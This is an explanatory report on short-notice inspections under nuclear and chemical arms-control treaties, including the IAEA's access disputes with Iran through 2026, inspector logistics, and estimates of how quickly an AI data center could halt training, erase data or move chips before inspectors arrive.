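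The IAEA notifies the US government at least 24 hours before its team arrives at the location. For places under the Commerce Department's rules, Section 784.4 then requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent "as soon as possible". The department also requires a contact person or deputy whom BIS can reach at any hour.

Under US Code's *22 USC 8122*, the notice to the company must include:

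- the purpose of the visit and why the IAEA chose the location
- the planned activities
- the expected start and length
- the inspectors' names and titles

If officials cannot deliver the notice, they may post it prominently at the location. The law also bars inspectors from accessing pricing, personnel, research and several other kinds of data, unless the protocol requires that access.

The company gets less than 24 hours' warning, because the 24-hour notice period starts when the IAEA notifies the government. The shorter warning helps inspectors if the company is hiding something from its own government. If the government is the violator, it has the full 24 hours and can warn the site at once.

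If the owner refuses entry, the government can seek a warrant from a federal district judge or a magistrate judge, under the definitions in *22 USC 8102*. The warrant can limit what the inspectors may do. Argentina raised a similar problem in 1996, commenting that gaining access to private property might take more than 24 hours. If a warrant came too late for a visit to a declared workshop, the government could offer the IAEA another way to answer its question, but the protocol allows no such substitute on a nuclear site.

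### How widely the IAEA can use the right

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, including complementary access, routine inspections and design visits. The agency's overview doesn't count complementary access separately or report how much notice inspectors gave, so the trials and the cases in the 2014 guide remain the better evidence on notice.

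At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared nuclear material or activity, so a protocol does not quickly settle that question, which Iraq had raised.

The right of complementary access also has large gaps. As of October 2024, eight states with significant nuclear activities, including North Korea, Syria, Brazil and Argentina, had not begun to negotiate a protocol, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Russia's and China's protocols give inspectors no physical access to facilities, and India's does not provide for complementary access.

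### What sampling can find after a clean-up

As at centrifuge plants, inspectors wipe surfaces such as a vent grate or the top of a filing cabinet to collect stray uranium particles. They usually take several samples from the same spot and leave one at the facility. Some national authorities keep another. If a state disputes the result, a laboratory can test a second sample.

In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA's Director General said Iran had also tried to "sanitize" the locations. Iran either did not answer the agency's questions about the particles or gave answers that were not technically credible. At other times, it has refused access altogether.

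These cases show that particles can remain at a site after a state has tried to clean it, which makes them far more durable evidence than anything a crew can take away by lorry. The cases do not show how often this happens, because if a state had cleaned a building completely, the samples would have been negative and the case would not be on the list.

Particles show that processed uranium, or something contaminated with it, was once in a place, but inspectors may still need records, equipment or a truthful explanation to learn what the state was doing there. In Iran, the clean-up made that harder to find out.

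Sampling would also fail at a workshop that makes centrifuge parts and has never handled uranium. If the state has declared the workshop, inspectors may examine the machines and relevant production and shipping records. A crew could remove much of this equipment and paperwork within the notice period. The 24-hour rule therefore works much better against a hidden uranium laboratory than against a hidden centrifuge-parts factory.

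## The Iran nuclear deal and access in Iran, 2015 to 2026

The Additional Protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice for most visits, but it sets no deadline for settling a dispute if a state refuses to let inspectors in. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol before ratifying it, and accepted a 24-day deadline for settling disputes over access, under a procedure that was to last 15 years.

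### The 24-day procedure

The procedure is in Section Q of the deal's first annex and covers only places that Iran has not declared. If the IAEA suspects undeclared nuclear material or activities at such a place, or a breach of the deal, it must explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer does not satisfy it, the IAEA may request access, giving its reasons in writing, and the 24 days start with that request.

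| Latest day after the request for access | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access, or on another way to settle the concern |
| 21 | If they have not agreed, the Joint Commission advises on how to settle it |
| 24 | Iran carries out what the procedure has decided |

The Joint Commission had eight members, one for each party to the deal. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the European Union and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China. They lost that majority in May 2018, when the United States left the deal. The remaining four then needed a fifth vote from Russia, China or Iran.

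The 24 days were the maximum time Iran could dispute a request for access, and are easy to confuse with the protocol's 24 hours, the minimum notice the IAEA had to give. Section Q left the protocol in place, so the IAEA could still give a day's notice for an undeclared location and Iran could open it the next day. The 24-day limit mattered only if Iran did not, and it never applied to declared facilities such as the Natanz enrichment site, where the IAEA could ask for access every day.

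Section Q counts the 14 days from the IAEA's "original request for access" but does not specify whether an ordinary notice under the protocol counts as that request. It also sets no time limit on the clarification stage. If the IAEA sent its questions on 1 March, spent a month trying to get usable answers and requested access on 1 April, Iran would have to act by 25 April, 55 days after it learned what the IAEA suspected.

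Iran could also propose an alternative to access. If the IAEA accepted the alternative but it did not settle the concern, the dispute would go to the Joint Commission. The 14-day limit arguably does not cover the time spent trying the alternative, so the process could take longer than 24 days. It could also end without inspectors entering the building, because Iran must carry out the "necessary means", which could be something less than a visit.

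Critics of the deal argued in 2015 that Iran could clear out a small workshop or laboratory in 24 days. The Obama administration replied that uranium contamination is so hard to remove that inspectors would still find it. Both claims can be true because they concern different evidence. The deal also prohibited work that may leave no uranium particles, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer.

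### Four undeclared locations

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), one of several reports to its Board of Governors with that title, describes four places that Iran had not declared.

| Location | What the IAEA thinks happened there | Clearing | Samples in 2019 or 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both | Scraping and landscaping from November 2018 | February 2019 | Several types of processed uranium |
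| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium ore, 1999 to 2003 | Most buildings demolished in 2004 | August 2020 | Particles consistent with uranium conversion |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Signs of clearing from July 2019 | 2020 | Processed uranium, including depleted uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of a uranium metal disc | Levelled in 2003 and 2004 | None | IAEA saw no value in a visit |

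At Turquzabad, crews started scraping the ground about three months before inspectors took samples. The inspectors still found several types of uranium particle, including some low-enriched ones containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. But the IAEA concluded that some of the storage containers had been removed intact in 2018. It does not know where they went, and the samples could not show this. Iran says it dismantled all of the containers on the spot.

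According to the IAEA's March 2020 report in the same series, the agency wrote to Iran about the uranium disc on 5 July 2019, about Varamin on 9 August and about Marivan on 21 August. Iran answered none of the letters. On 26 and 27 January 2020, the IAEA asked to take samples at Varamin and Marivan on 28 and 30 January, which gave Iran more than the minimum 24 hours' notice. Iran replied on 27 January that it could not provide access to either site.

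Iran explained the next day that it refused to recognise "any allegation on past activities" because it had cooperated with an IAEA inquiry into its past nuclear work as part of the deal, and the Board had closed that inquiry in December 2015. Iran also objected to the evidence. Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, argued that the requests relied on fake documents, supposedly obtained by Israeli spies, and that accepting them would set an illegitimate precedent.

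The IAEA answered that it had made the requests under Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, not under the deal. The 24-day clock therefore never started. According to the IAEA's June 2020 report, Iran wrote that month that it was willing to cooperate but that "legal ambiguities" remained, and that its position on such a "non-urgent issue" should not count as a denial. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement* supports part of Iran's case, noting that the suspected activities dated from before 2003 and were not continuing. However, the IAEA also wanted to know where any undeclared uranium was now, and uranium from 2003 is still usable.

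The Board called on Iran to cooperate that month. On 26 August 2020, in a joint statement with the IAEA (2020), Iran agreed to provide access "voluntarily". Inspectors took samples at Varamin before the end of August and visited Marivan that year. Iran's agreement came more than a year after the IAEA's letters about the two places and seven months after its request for access, nearly nine times the limit in Section Q.

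Faster access might not have saved much more evidence. Iran had demolished most of Varamin 16 years earlier. The clearing at Marivan began in July 2019, before the IAEA had written to Iran about it, so a deadline that started in January 2020 would have come too late to stop it. Inspectors found processed uranium at both places anyway. At Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA stopped pursuing the matter in January 2022, partly because the levelling was so thorough and partly because Iran had provided so little information.

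In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025, Grossi said that Iran's efforts to sanitize Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad had impeded the IAEA's work. He concluded that the three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA could not determine whether the nuclear material involved was still outside its monitoring.

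Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage at Varamin or Turquzabad. In a reply that the IAEA circulated in June 2025, Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage or another malicious act. Sabotage could in principle explain stray particles, but not why crews cleared the ground at Turquzabad before the inspectors came. In 2023, the IAEA accepted Iran's explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan as possible and stopped treating that question as outstanding. It still believes Iran carried out undeclared tests there.

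### The end of short-notice access

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and its other nuclear commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021. The United States had reimposed sanctions after leaving the deal, and Iran's parliament had passed a law in December 2020 to end the extra monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief. The IAEA has had no complementary access in Iran since then, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, so it cannot tell how many Iran has.

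Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear facilities under Iran's older safeguards agreement. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of that agreement, because Iran had not cooperated fully over the undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

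The IAEA's September 2025 report describes new terms that Iran proposed in August 2025. The IAEA would have to request inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. Iran would report on the damaged facilities within a month of an agreement, and only then negotiate over how to cooperate there. These terms would have replaced a fixed notice period with permission that Iran could withhold indefinitely.

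The IAEA rejected any arrangement that departed from the safeguards agreement. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections at all declared facilities. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution requesting detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once since the strikes, except a power plant under construction, Newsday reported. But Iran told the IAEA that month that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The agency returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June.

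### The dispute in November 2026

By late November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to enter the bombed facilities for about 18 months. Bushehr was the only place it had inspected in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The most serious gap concerns Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% when the strikes began. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The gap in inspections has already lasted far longer than the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal.

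Nobody outside Iran can be sure where this uranium is. On the first day of the strikes, Iran's foreign minister told Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images do not show what the vehicles carried. Eighteen months is ample time to move the cylinders by lorry, if they survived and Iran could reach them.

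The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. It cancelled its first visit to the plant when the strikes began, and Iran has since said that the plant was also attacked. The IAEA told its Board in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

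The IAEA says inspections must resume without further delay. It encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing Grossi's assurance that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the damaged facilities.

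Iranian officials blame the attacks for the disruption to inspections. In August the head of Iran's atomic agency said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites without an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November a foreign ministry spokesman complained that the IAEA had not identified "military aggression" as the main cause of the disruption (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). At the end of that month, the head of Iran's atomic agency insisted that the IAEA condemn the strikes before demanding access (Benari, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*, 2026).

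Iran's security argument has some merit. A state that expects more bombing has reason to keep the location of its surviving uranium secret, and a leaked inspection report could reveal it. But a state diverting the uranium to a weapons programme could make the same argument, and neither the 24-hour rule nor the 24-day procedure gives inspectors a way to tell the two motives apart.

### What remains of the deal

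The deal was a set of commitments that the parties called voluntary, not a treaty, and the UN Security Council endorsed it in a resolution. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause in that resolution to bring back the earlier UN resolutions against Iran, which they regard as restored since late September. Iran, Russia and China disagree and say the endorsing resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The IAEA's Board treats the earlier resolutions as back in force and has asked for reports on whether Iran complies with six of them. Section Q no longer operates under either view.

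Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it. Iran says it will respect its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as it remains a member.

Iran kept to the deal's monitoring arrangements for about five of the access procedure's intended 15 years. During that time, the IAEA could have started the 24-day clock and, if Iran missed the deadline, shown the date on which it did. The deadline no longer applied once Iran withdrew its consent. A written time limit can restrain delay only while the inspected state accepts the rules that contain it.

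## Points of entry, visas and aircraft

A government that has agreed to short-notice inspections can still block them by taking a month to issue a visa. The treaties therefore have states approve inspectors, issue visas, name airports and assign aircraft clearance numbers while nobody is under suspicion, so that only the journey is left for the day of the request.

In PNNL's *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), Rockwood, the main author of the Model Additional Protocol, described how the IAEA used to get its inspectors approved. It would send a state a few names and wait for its approval, and new inspectors often waited more than a year before their first inspection. She said visas were also an obstacle to unannounced visits, because inspectors had to apply at the embassy of the country they planned to inspect, which gave it warning.

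### What states must arrange in advance

The table compares the rules in the OPCW's text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US version of the Additional Protocol as explained in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), and the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State accepts an inspector unless it objects within | 30 days | 3 months | 30 days |
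| Deadline for visas | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list of inspectors | One month after a request | 48 hours after an application, or on arrival |
| Length of visas | At least two years | At least one year | As long as the inspection needs |
| Travel from a point of entry to any site | Within 12 hours | No rule | Within 24 hours |
| Standing clearance number for special flights | Yes | No rule | Yes |

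The Additional Protocol does not need rules on airports because its notice period runs until inspectors get access, and the IAEA can give notice when inspectors are already in the country.

### Lists of inspectors and the right to object

Under all three treaties, a state that does not object to a proposed inspector is treated as having accepted them, though it can still object later. Under the chemical and test ban treaties, a later objection takes effect after 30 days. Those two treaties also bar a state from trying to remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection, so it cannot delay the visit by rejecting inspectors.

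A government could also reject the best specialists years before an inspection, without giving a reason. If the rejections leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the OPCW's Director-General can refer the matter to the Executive Council. A referral may put pressure on the government, but it does not reinstate the inspector. Rockwood said in 2006 that no state had rejected all of the IAEA's inspectors. Objections usually concerned one person's language skills or, in earlier years, whether the inspector's own country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

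The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both bar nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team, although the requesting state may send an observer. The American statute *22 USC 8162* bars IAEA inspectors who are nationals of countries that the United States has designated as supporters of terrorism.

The test ban treaty also lets member states nominate inspectors, alongside those the CTBTO proposes. According to the US government analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a state could later remove its own nominee simply by declaring that the person can no longer do the job. An ally of the accused state could in principle use this to withdraw its experts.

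These lists also take time to set up. The CTBTO has up to 60 days after its treaty enters into force to circulate the first list, and states then have 30 days to object. If a suspicious explosion happened in the first three months, there might be no accepted inspectors to send. There is time to prepare, because the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last required ratification. According to Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues' *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (2013), some states, including Australia, have already passed laws that will apply when the treaty enters into force.

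### Visas that do not reveal a visit

A two-year visa does not reveal when its holder will travel. The Additional Protocol has a similar arrangement, and some states waive visas for inspectors who carry a United Nations travel document.

The test ban treaty's 48-hour visa deadline protects surprise less well, but the accused state will already know about the request. If the Executive Council takes its full four days to approve the inspection, the team must land within the next 48 hours. An inspector who applied for a visa after the vote could spend all of that time waiting for it, so the option of a visa on arrival matters.

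Valid visas do not guarantee access. Davenport and Masterson report in *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran* that 285 inspectors were assigned to Iran in 2020. Iran kept issuing one-year visas after it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, but inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

### Airports, flight plans and equipment

Each state chooses its own points of entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires that a team be able to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours, so a large country may need several. A state can change its list, but the change takes effect only after 30 days, which prevents it from closing the nearest airport when a request arrives.

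The 12-hour rule also helps explain the 36-hour limit for reaching an undeclared site. That limit leaves 12 hours for the journey after the 24 hours allowed for deciding the perimeter.

If scheduled flights are too slow, the OPCW can charter an aircraft. Every member must give the OPCW a standing diplomatic clearance number so that it does not have to negotiate permission for each flight. The OPCW must send a flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft leaves its last airfield outside the destination country's airspace, and that country must approve the plan at least three hours before the departure.

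This can give away more warning than the notice period does. If the last leg takes *L* hours, the state receives the flight plan at least

6 + *L* hours before landing.

Filing a flight plan six hours before a nine-hour direct flight gives 15 hours' warning, three more than the minimum notice. The plan identifies the flight as an inspection aircraft but does not name the site. The OPCW could avoid the extra warning by stopping to refuel within six hours' flight of the point of entry.

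The test ban treaty has the same deadlines for flight plans. But if the CTBTO uses a military aircraft, it must ask the inspected state for permission to enter its airspace, so the journey again depends on the government under suspicion.

When the team arrives, the state may check that the team's equipment matches the approved list and carries the right documents, and may exclude anything that does not. The checks do not extend the deadline for reaching the site, but an error in the paperwork could still leave the team without an important instrument. Chemical inspectors may ask to borrow equipment at the site, but they would then be relying on the suspected plant's own instruments.

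### A journey from The Hague

Suppose the OPCW receives a request to inspect an undeclared chemical plant in a remote region. The times below are invented but comply with the convention, and all are in one time zone. The state cooperates and accepts the requested perimeter while its officials check the equipment.

| Time | Hours after notice | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | – | Request arrives, and staff assemble the team and load equipment |
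| Monday 17:00 | 0 | OPCW names the site and sends the flight plan |
| Monday 18:00 | 1 | Aircraft leaves the Netherlands |
| Monday 22:00 | 5 | Aircraft lands outside the country to refuel |
| Tuesday 00:00 | 7 | Last leg begins |
| Tuesday 05:00 | 12 | Team lands at the point of entry |
| Tuesday 10:00 | 17 | Officials finish checking the equipment |
| Tuesday 22:00 | 29 | Team reaches the perimeter |
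| Wednesday 01:00 | 32 | Briefing ends and inspectors get access |

The long flight fits inside the notice period, so it doesn't add to the warning time. The journey within the country takes 12 of the 20 hours between landing and access, more than any other step. If the plant were an hour from the airport, warning time would fall from 32 hours to 21.

A government could also use the 11 hours before notice to prepare. If it heard of the request at once through the Executive Council, it would have 43 hours in total, though it might not know the site for the first 11.

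Travel would matter much less if the state kept the team outside until hour 120. For a test ban inspection launched from Vienna, travel within the country could take 24 hours, but the four days the Council has to vote would still be the longest step.

### The wait to enter Douma

In April 2018, inspectors from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission spent longer waiting for safe access to Douma, a town near Damascus, than they had spent getting to Syria. The mission has investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria since 2014. Syria had asked the OPCW to send the team, so this was not a challenge inspection.

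The OPCW's situation centre picked up reports of the attack on the evening of Saturday 7 April. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the organisation formed a team of nine on Monday, recalling some members from other missions and training courses. On Tuesday it gave Syria their names so that Syria could issue visas. The convention's standing visas evidently did not make this step unnecessary, at least for this kind of mission. Three inspectors reached Beirut on Thursday and the other six on Friday. The team travelled to Damascus on Saturday 14 April.

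Syrian and Russian officials then told the inspectors that security problems remained, and Syria offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus for interviews. Under an evacuation agreement, Syrian troops could not enter Douma, where Russian military police controlled security. United Nations security staff visited first, on 17 April. The OPCW (2018) told its Executive Council the next day that a large crowd had gathered at one site and that, at the other, the staff had come under gunfire and someone had set off an explosive.

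The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April and visited a second location on 25 April, according to an OPCW (2018) statement. They spent the last seven of the 14 days between the attack and the first visit waiting in Damascus, so better visa rules or a faster aircraft could have shortened only the first seven.

The two-week delay raised fears about the evidence, according to Inquirer News' *Chemical weapons watchdog says chlorine was used in Douma attack* (2019). Even so, the mission reported in March 2019 that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used chlorine as a weapon. It had samples from the scene and from people affected, interviews, and toxicology and ballistics studies. Some evidence survived the delay, though earlier access might have produced more.

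War has disrupted nuclear inspections in Iran, and the COVID-19 pandemic slowed them in many countries, though none of these were challenge inspections. According to Hiroshima for Peace, pandemic travel restrictions made the IAEA's work significantly harder, but governments had lifted or eased almost all of them by June 2022.

### Moving inspectors closer

An inspectorate can shorten its inspectors' journeys by opening a regional office. The IAEA has had one in Tokyo, where Heinonen was posted as an inspector (Heinonen 2020, *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*). Japan has enough inspection work to justify an office. According to Davenport and Masterson, the IAEA carried out 279 inspections at Japan's 125 declared facilities in 2019, more than five a week.

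Inspectors could also live in the country they inspect. In Iran they rotated in and out, but the 2015 deal gave them workspace near the nuclear facilities and daily access to the enrichment plants, which came close to a permanent presence.

Stationing inspectors at the site would remove transit time altogether, but it takes far more staff. Suppose a country has 20 declared sites and the inspectorate wants two people on duty at all hours. If each works 1,700 hours a year, one post needs

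2 × 8,760 / 1,700 ≈ 10 people.

| Where inspectors are based | Staff | Remaining journey | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional office abroad | About 10 | A flight and a drive | Only what they see on visits |
| Inspected country's capital | About 10 | A drive or domestic flight | Only what they see on visits |
| Each of the 20 sites | About 200 | Minutes | Daily routines, deliveries, visitors and breakdowns |

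The first two options assume that one pair of inspectors can handle every request, so simultaneous inspections would need more people. Inspectors in the capital would also be easy to watch. If the government saw them load their equipment into a car, it could warn the sites before the formal notice arrived.

Resident staff would be hard to justify for rare visits. The IAEA used complementary access only 140 times in the year to June 2022, or about once for each state with an Additional Protocol. Resident staff make more sense at a plant that needs constant checking. The operator could limit what they learn by giving them an office outside the sensitive area and admitting them only when they ask. Their journey would still be only a few minutes' walk.

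Resident inspectors can watch only the sites where they are stationed. If a state built a secret plant elsewhere, a team would still have to travel there.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) considers who should inspect AI by examining 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. The paper recommends that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

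The proposal does not specify lists of inspectors or resident staff, but a bilateral agreement would need different rules on both. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centers, the inspectors would probably be nationals of the country that requested the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes such nationals from a challenge inspection. Each side would have a strong reason to object to individual inspectors, and to keep any who lived at a site away from its computers.

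## How fast a data center can stop, erase and move

An operator can stop a training run in under a minute, so even inspectors who lived at the data center, a few minutes' walk from the machines, could arrive too late to see it in progress. Removing the chips would take days or weeks. Engineers have measured many of these speeds to reduce the time that large clusters lose to hardware failures.

### The running job

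Most of the measurements come from two recent papers. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that trained a model with 102 billion weights, or parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Meta with about 98,000 H100 chips in four buildings.

In most large training runs the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, recorded the power draw of a 40 MW training cluster falling at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault. At that rate, a drop of the full 40 MW would take about 0.2 seconds. A large gas turbine that balances the grid may change its output by only 0.5 MW per second.

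Because such swings can damage the grid, engineers are finding ways to smooth them. Jensen and colleagues built a battery system for server racks that, in their example, limits changes in the cluster's power to 2 MW per second, so a 40 MW drop would take at least 20 seconds. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a similar device that spreads the change over 30 seconds or more. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), Nvidia offers a "power burner" mode that manages the fall in power when a job ends. A meter outside the building may therefore register a stop some seconds late, but this delay doesn't matter when inspectors are still hours away.

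A large cluster could also finish a prohibited run before the inspectors arrived. In the Meta tests, each chip sustained about 4.5 × 10^14 operations a second, so the whole cluster would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in

10^24 / (98,304 × 4.5 × 10^14) ≈ 22,600 seconds,

or about 6.3 hours, roughly half the minimum notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Chip memory

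During a run, the chips' memory holds the current weights and a large volume of intermediate results. In the Meta tests, the weights changed with each new step, about every 20 seconds. This memory is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off.

Losing the contents of chip memory may matter less than it seems, because a checkpoint preserves the most useful part. Lablup's cluster had about 97 terabytes of chip memory, but each checkpoint took up only 1.3 terabytes. Inspectors who had the checkpoint would mainly lack intermediate results that the engineers never meant to keep. The loss would matter more if they suspected that the checkpoint came from a different job.

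Some diagnostic records are just as short-lived. Meta's engineers use a tool that collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds to find faulty machines. The data is held in the servers' main memory and takes up less than 1 megabyte per chip. It would be lost in a shutdown unless the site had arranged to save it.

### Logs and checkpoints in storage

Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. Lablup's cluster saved one about every 2.2 hours for most of its run, and each save took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds.

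Old checkpoints accumulate in storage. Lablup counted 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, and stored data grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes in that time, mainly because of checkpoints. Inspectors could use a series of checkpoints to see how a run had progressed, which the latest one alone might not show.

The time an operator would need to destroy this material depends on the method and, for overwriting, on the amount of data. At 250 gigabytes a second, the maximum write speed of Lablup's storage system, overwriting 963 terabytes would take a little over an hour.

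The time cryptographic erasure takes does not depend on the amount of data. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that this typically takes "a fraction of a second", and published the final version that September (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). A large site has many drives and perhaps many keys, so erasing everything might take minutes.

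Erasure can also fail. According to NIST's draft, someone who holds a backup of the key could still recover the data, and data stored before the drive's encryption was turned on may survive. Even a successful erasure leaves the encrypted data on the drive, so inspectors might be able to tell that the site had stored something large, but not what it was.

### Copies of the model sent elsewhere

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and the operator stores each one in two bytes. The weights then take up 4 terabytes, or 32,000 gigabits. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second could send them in

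32,000 / 400 = 80 seconds.

The transfer would take longer if the storage at either end were slower than the link. Lablup's cluster wrote its checkpoints at an average of 40 gigabytes per second, and at that speed the transfer would take 100 seconds. It would take 53 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

The weights are enough to run the model, but to resume training smoothly, an operator also needs the optimizer state, a set of running statistics that determine how far to adjust each weight. Lablup's checkpoints, which include both, took up about 12.7 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a full checkpoint of the 2-trillion-parameter model would be about 25 terabytes and take 8.5 minutes to cross the 400-gigabit link.

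Once a copy of the model has left the site, inspectors can learn less from finding nothing there, because the operator could have erased everything and continued the run in another building or country. But inspectors might find the second copy, and the company that carried the traffic may have a record of its volume.

### Network cables

A site's network shows whether its chips could have trained a model together. Operators can regroup chips in software without changing the cabling. In the Meta tests, setting up the connections among 98,000 chips took about 200 seconds.

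Removing the cables would take much longer. Lablup's cluster has one 400-gigabit port for each chip, so a site with 100,000 chips connected the same way would have at least 100,000 cables. If each cable took a technician one minute to unplug, which is only a guess, 100 technicians would need about 17 hours.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests restricting the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. If inspectors checked the cables and left, the operator might be able to rewire the site within days, so the restriction would need continuous monitoring.

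### Chips and racks

A site with 100,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips) would have about 1,390 racks if each held 72. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a large cluster that initially allowed 960 watts per chip. At that level, the site's chips alone would need about 96 MW.

The estimate of removal time is based on assumptions rather than measurements. The assumptions are that a packed rack weighs 1.5 tonnes, a lorry carries 12 racks, and a crew needs four hours to drain the coolant from one rack, disconnect it and load it. Clearing the site would then take 116 lorry loads. The figures in the table are for crews working in shifts around the clock.

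| Crews at work | Racks a day | Lorries a day | Days to clear the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 5 | 23 |
| 20 | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| 60 | 360 | 30 | 4 |

If each rack took eight hours, all the times would double. The operator would also need enough lifting equipment and loading bays, and somewhere to put the racks.

The convention allows up to 120 hours between notice and access at an undeclared chemical site. In that time, 20 crews could remove 600 of a data center's racks, or 43% of the total, in 50 lorries. If the convention's exit rules applied to the data center and recording started as late as they allow, the first 10 lorries would leave unrecorded and the other 40 would be logged.

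An operator might not need to clear the whole site. If a treaty limited the number of chips and a company had declared 90,000 of its 100,000, it would have to move only 139 racks. Twenty crews could do this in a little over a day, using 12 lorries. Inspectors who arrived after five days could still confirm that the site was a large data center, but they could not rely on their chip count.

### Cooling and power supply

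The heaviest equipment is also the easiest to see from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images at 50-centimetre resolution can show data halls, substations, backup generators and cooling towers, but not the chips inside.

Removing transformers and cooling towers would probably take weeks, and the work might be visible from space. If inspectors found empty halls with a power supply of 100 MW or more, they would have good reason to ask what the site had been built for and where the equipment had gone.

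### What stopping and erasing cost the operator

A training run can pause with little loss of time or work if a checkpoint survives. According to Salpekar and colleagues, restarting a job on about 100,000 chips takes up to 10 minutes. On Lablup's smaller cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. Lablup also found that 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each. An operator who planned a stop could save a checkpoint first and lose almost no work.

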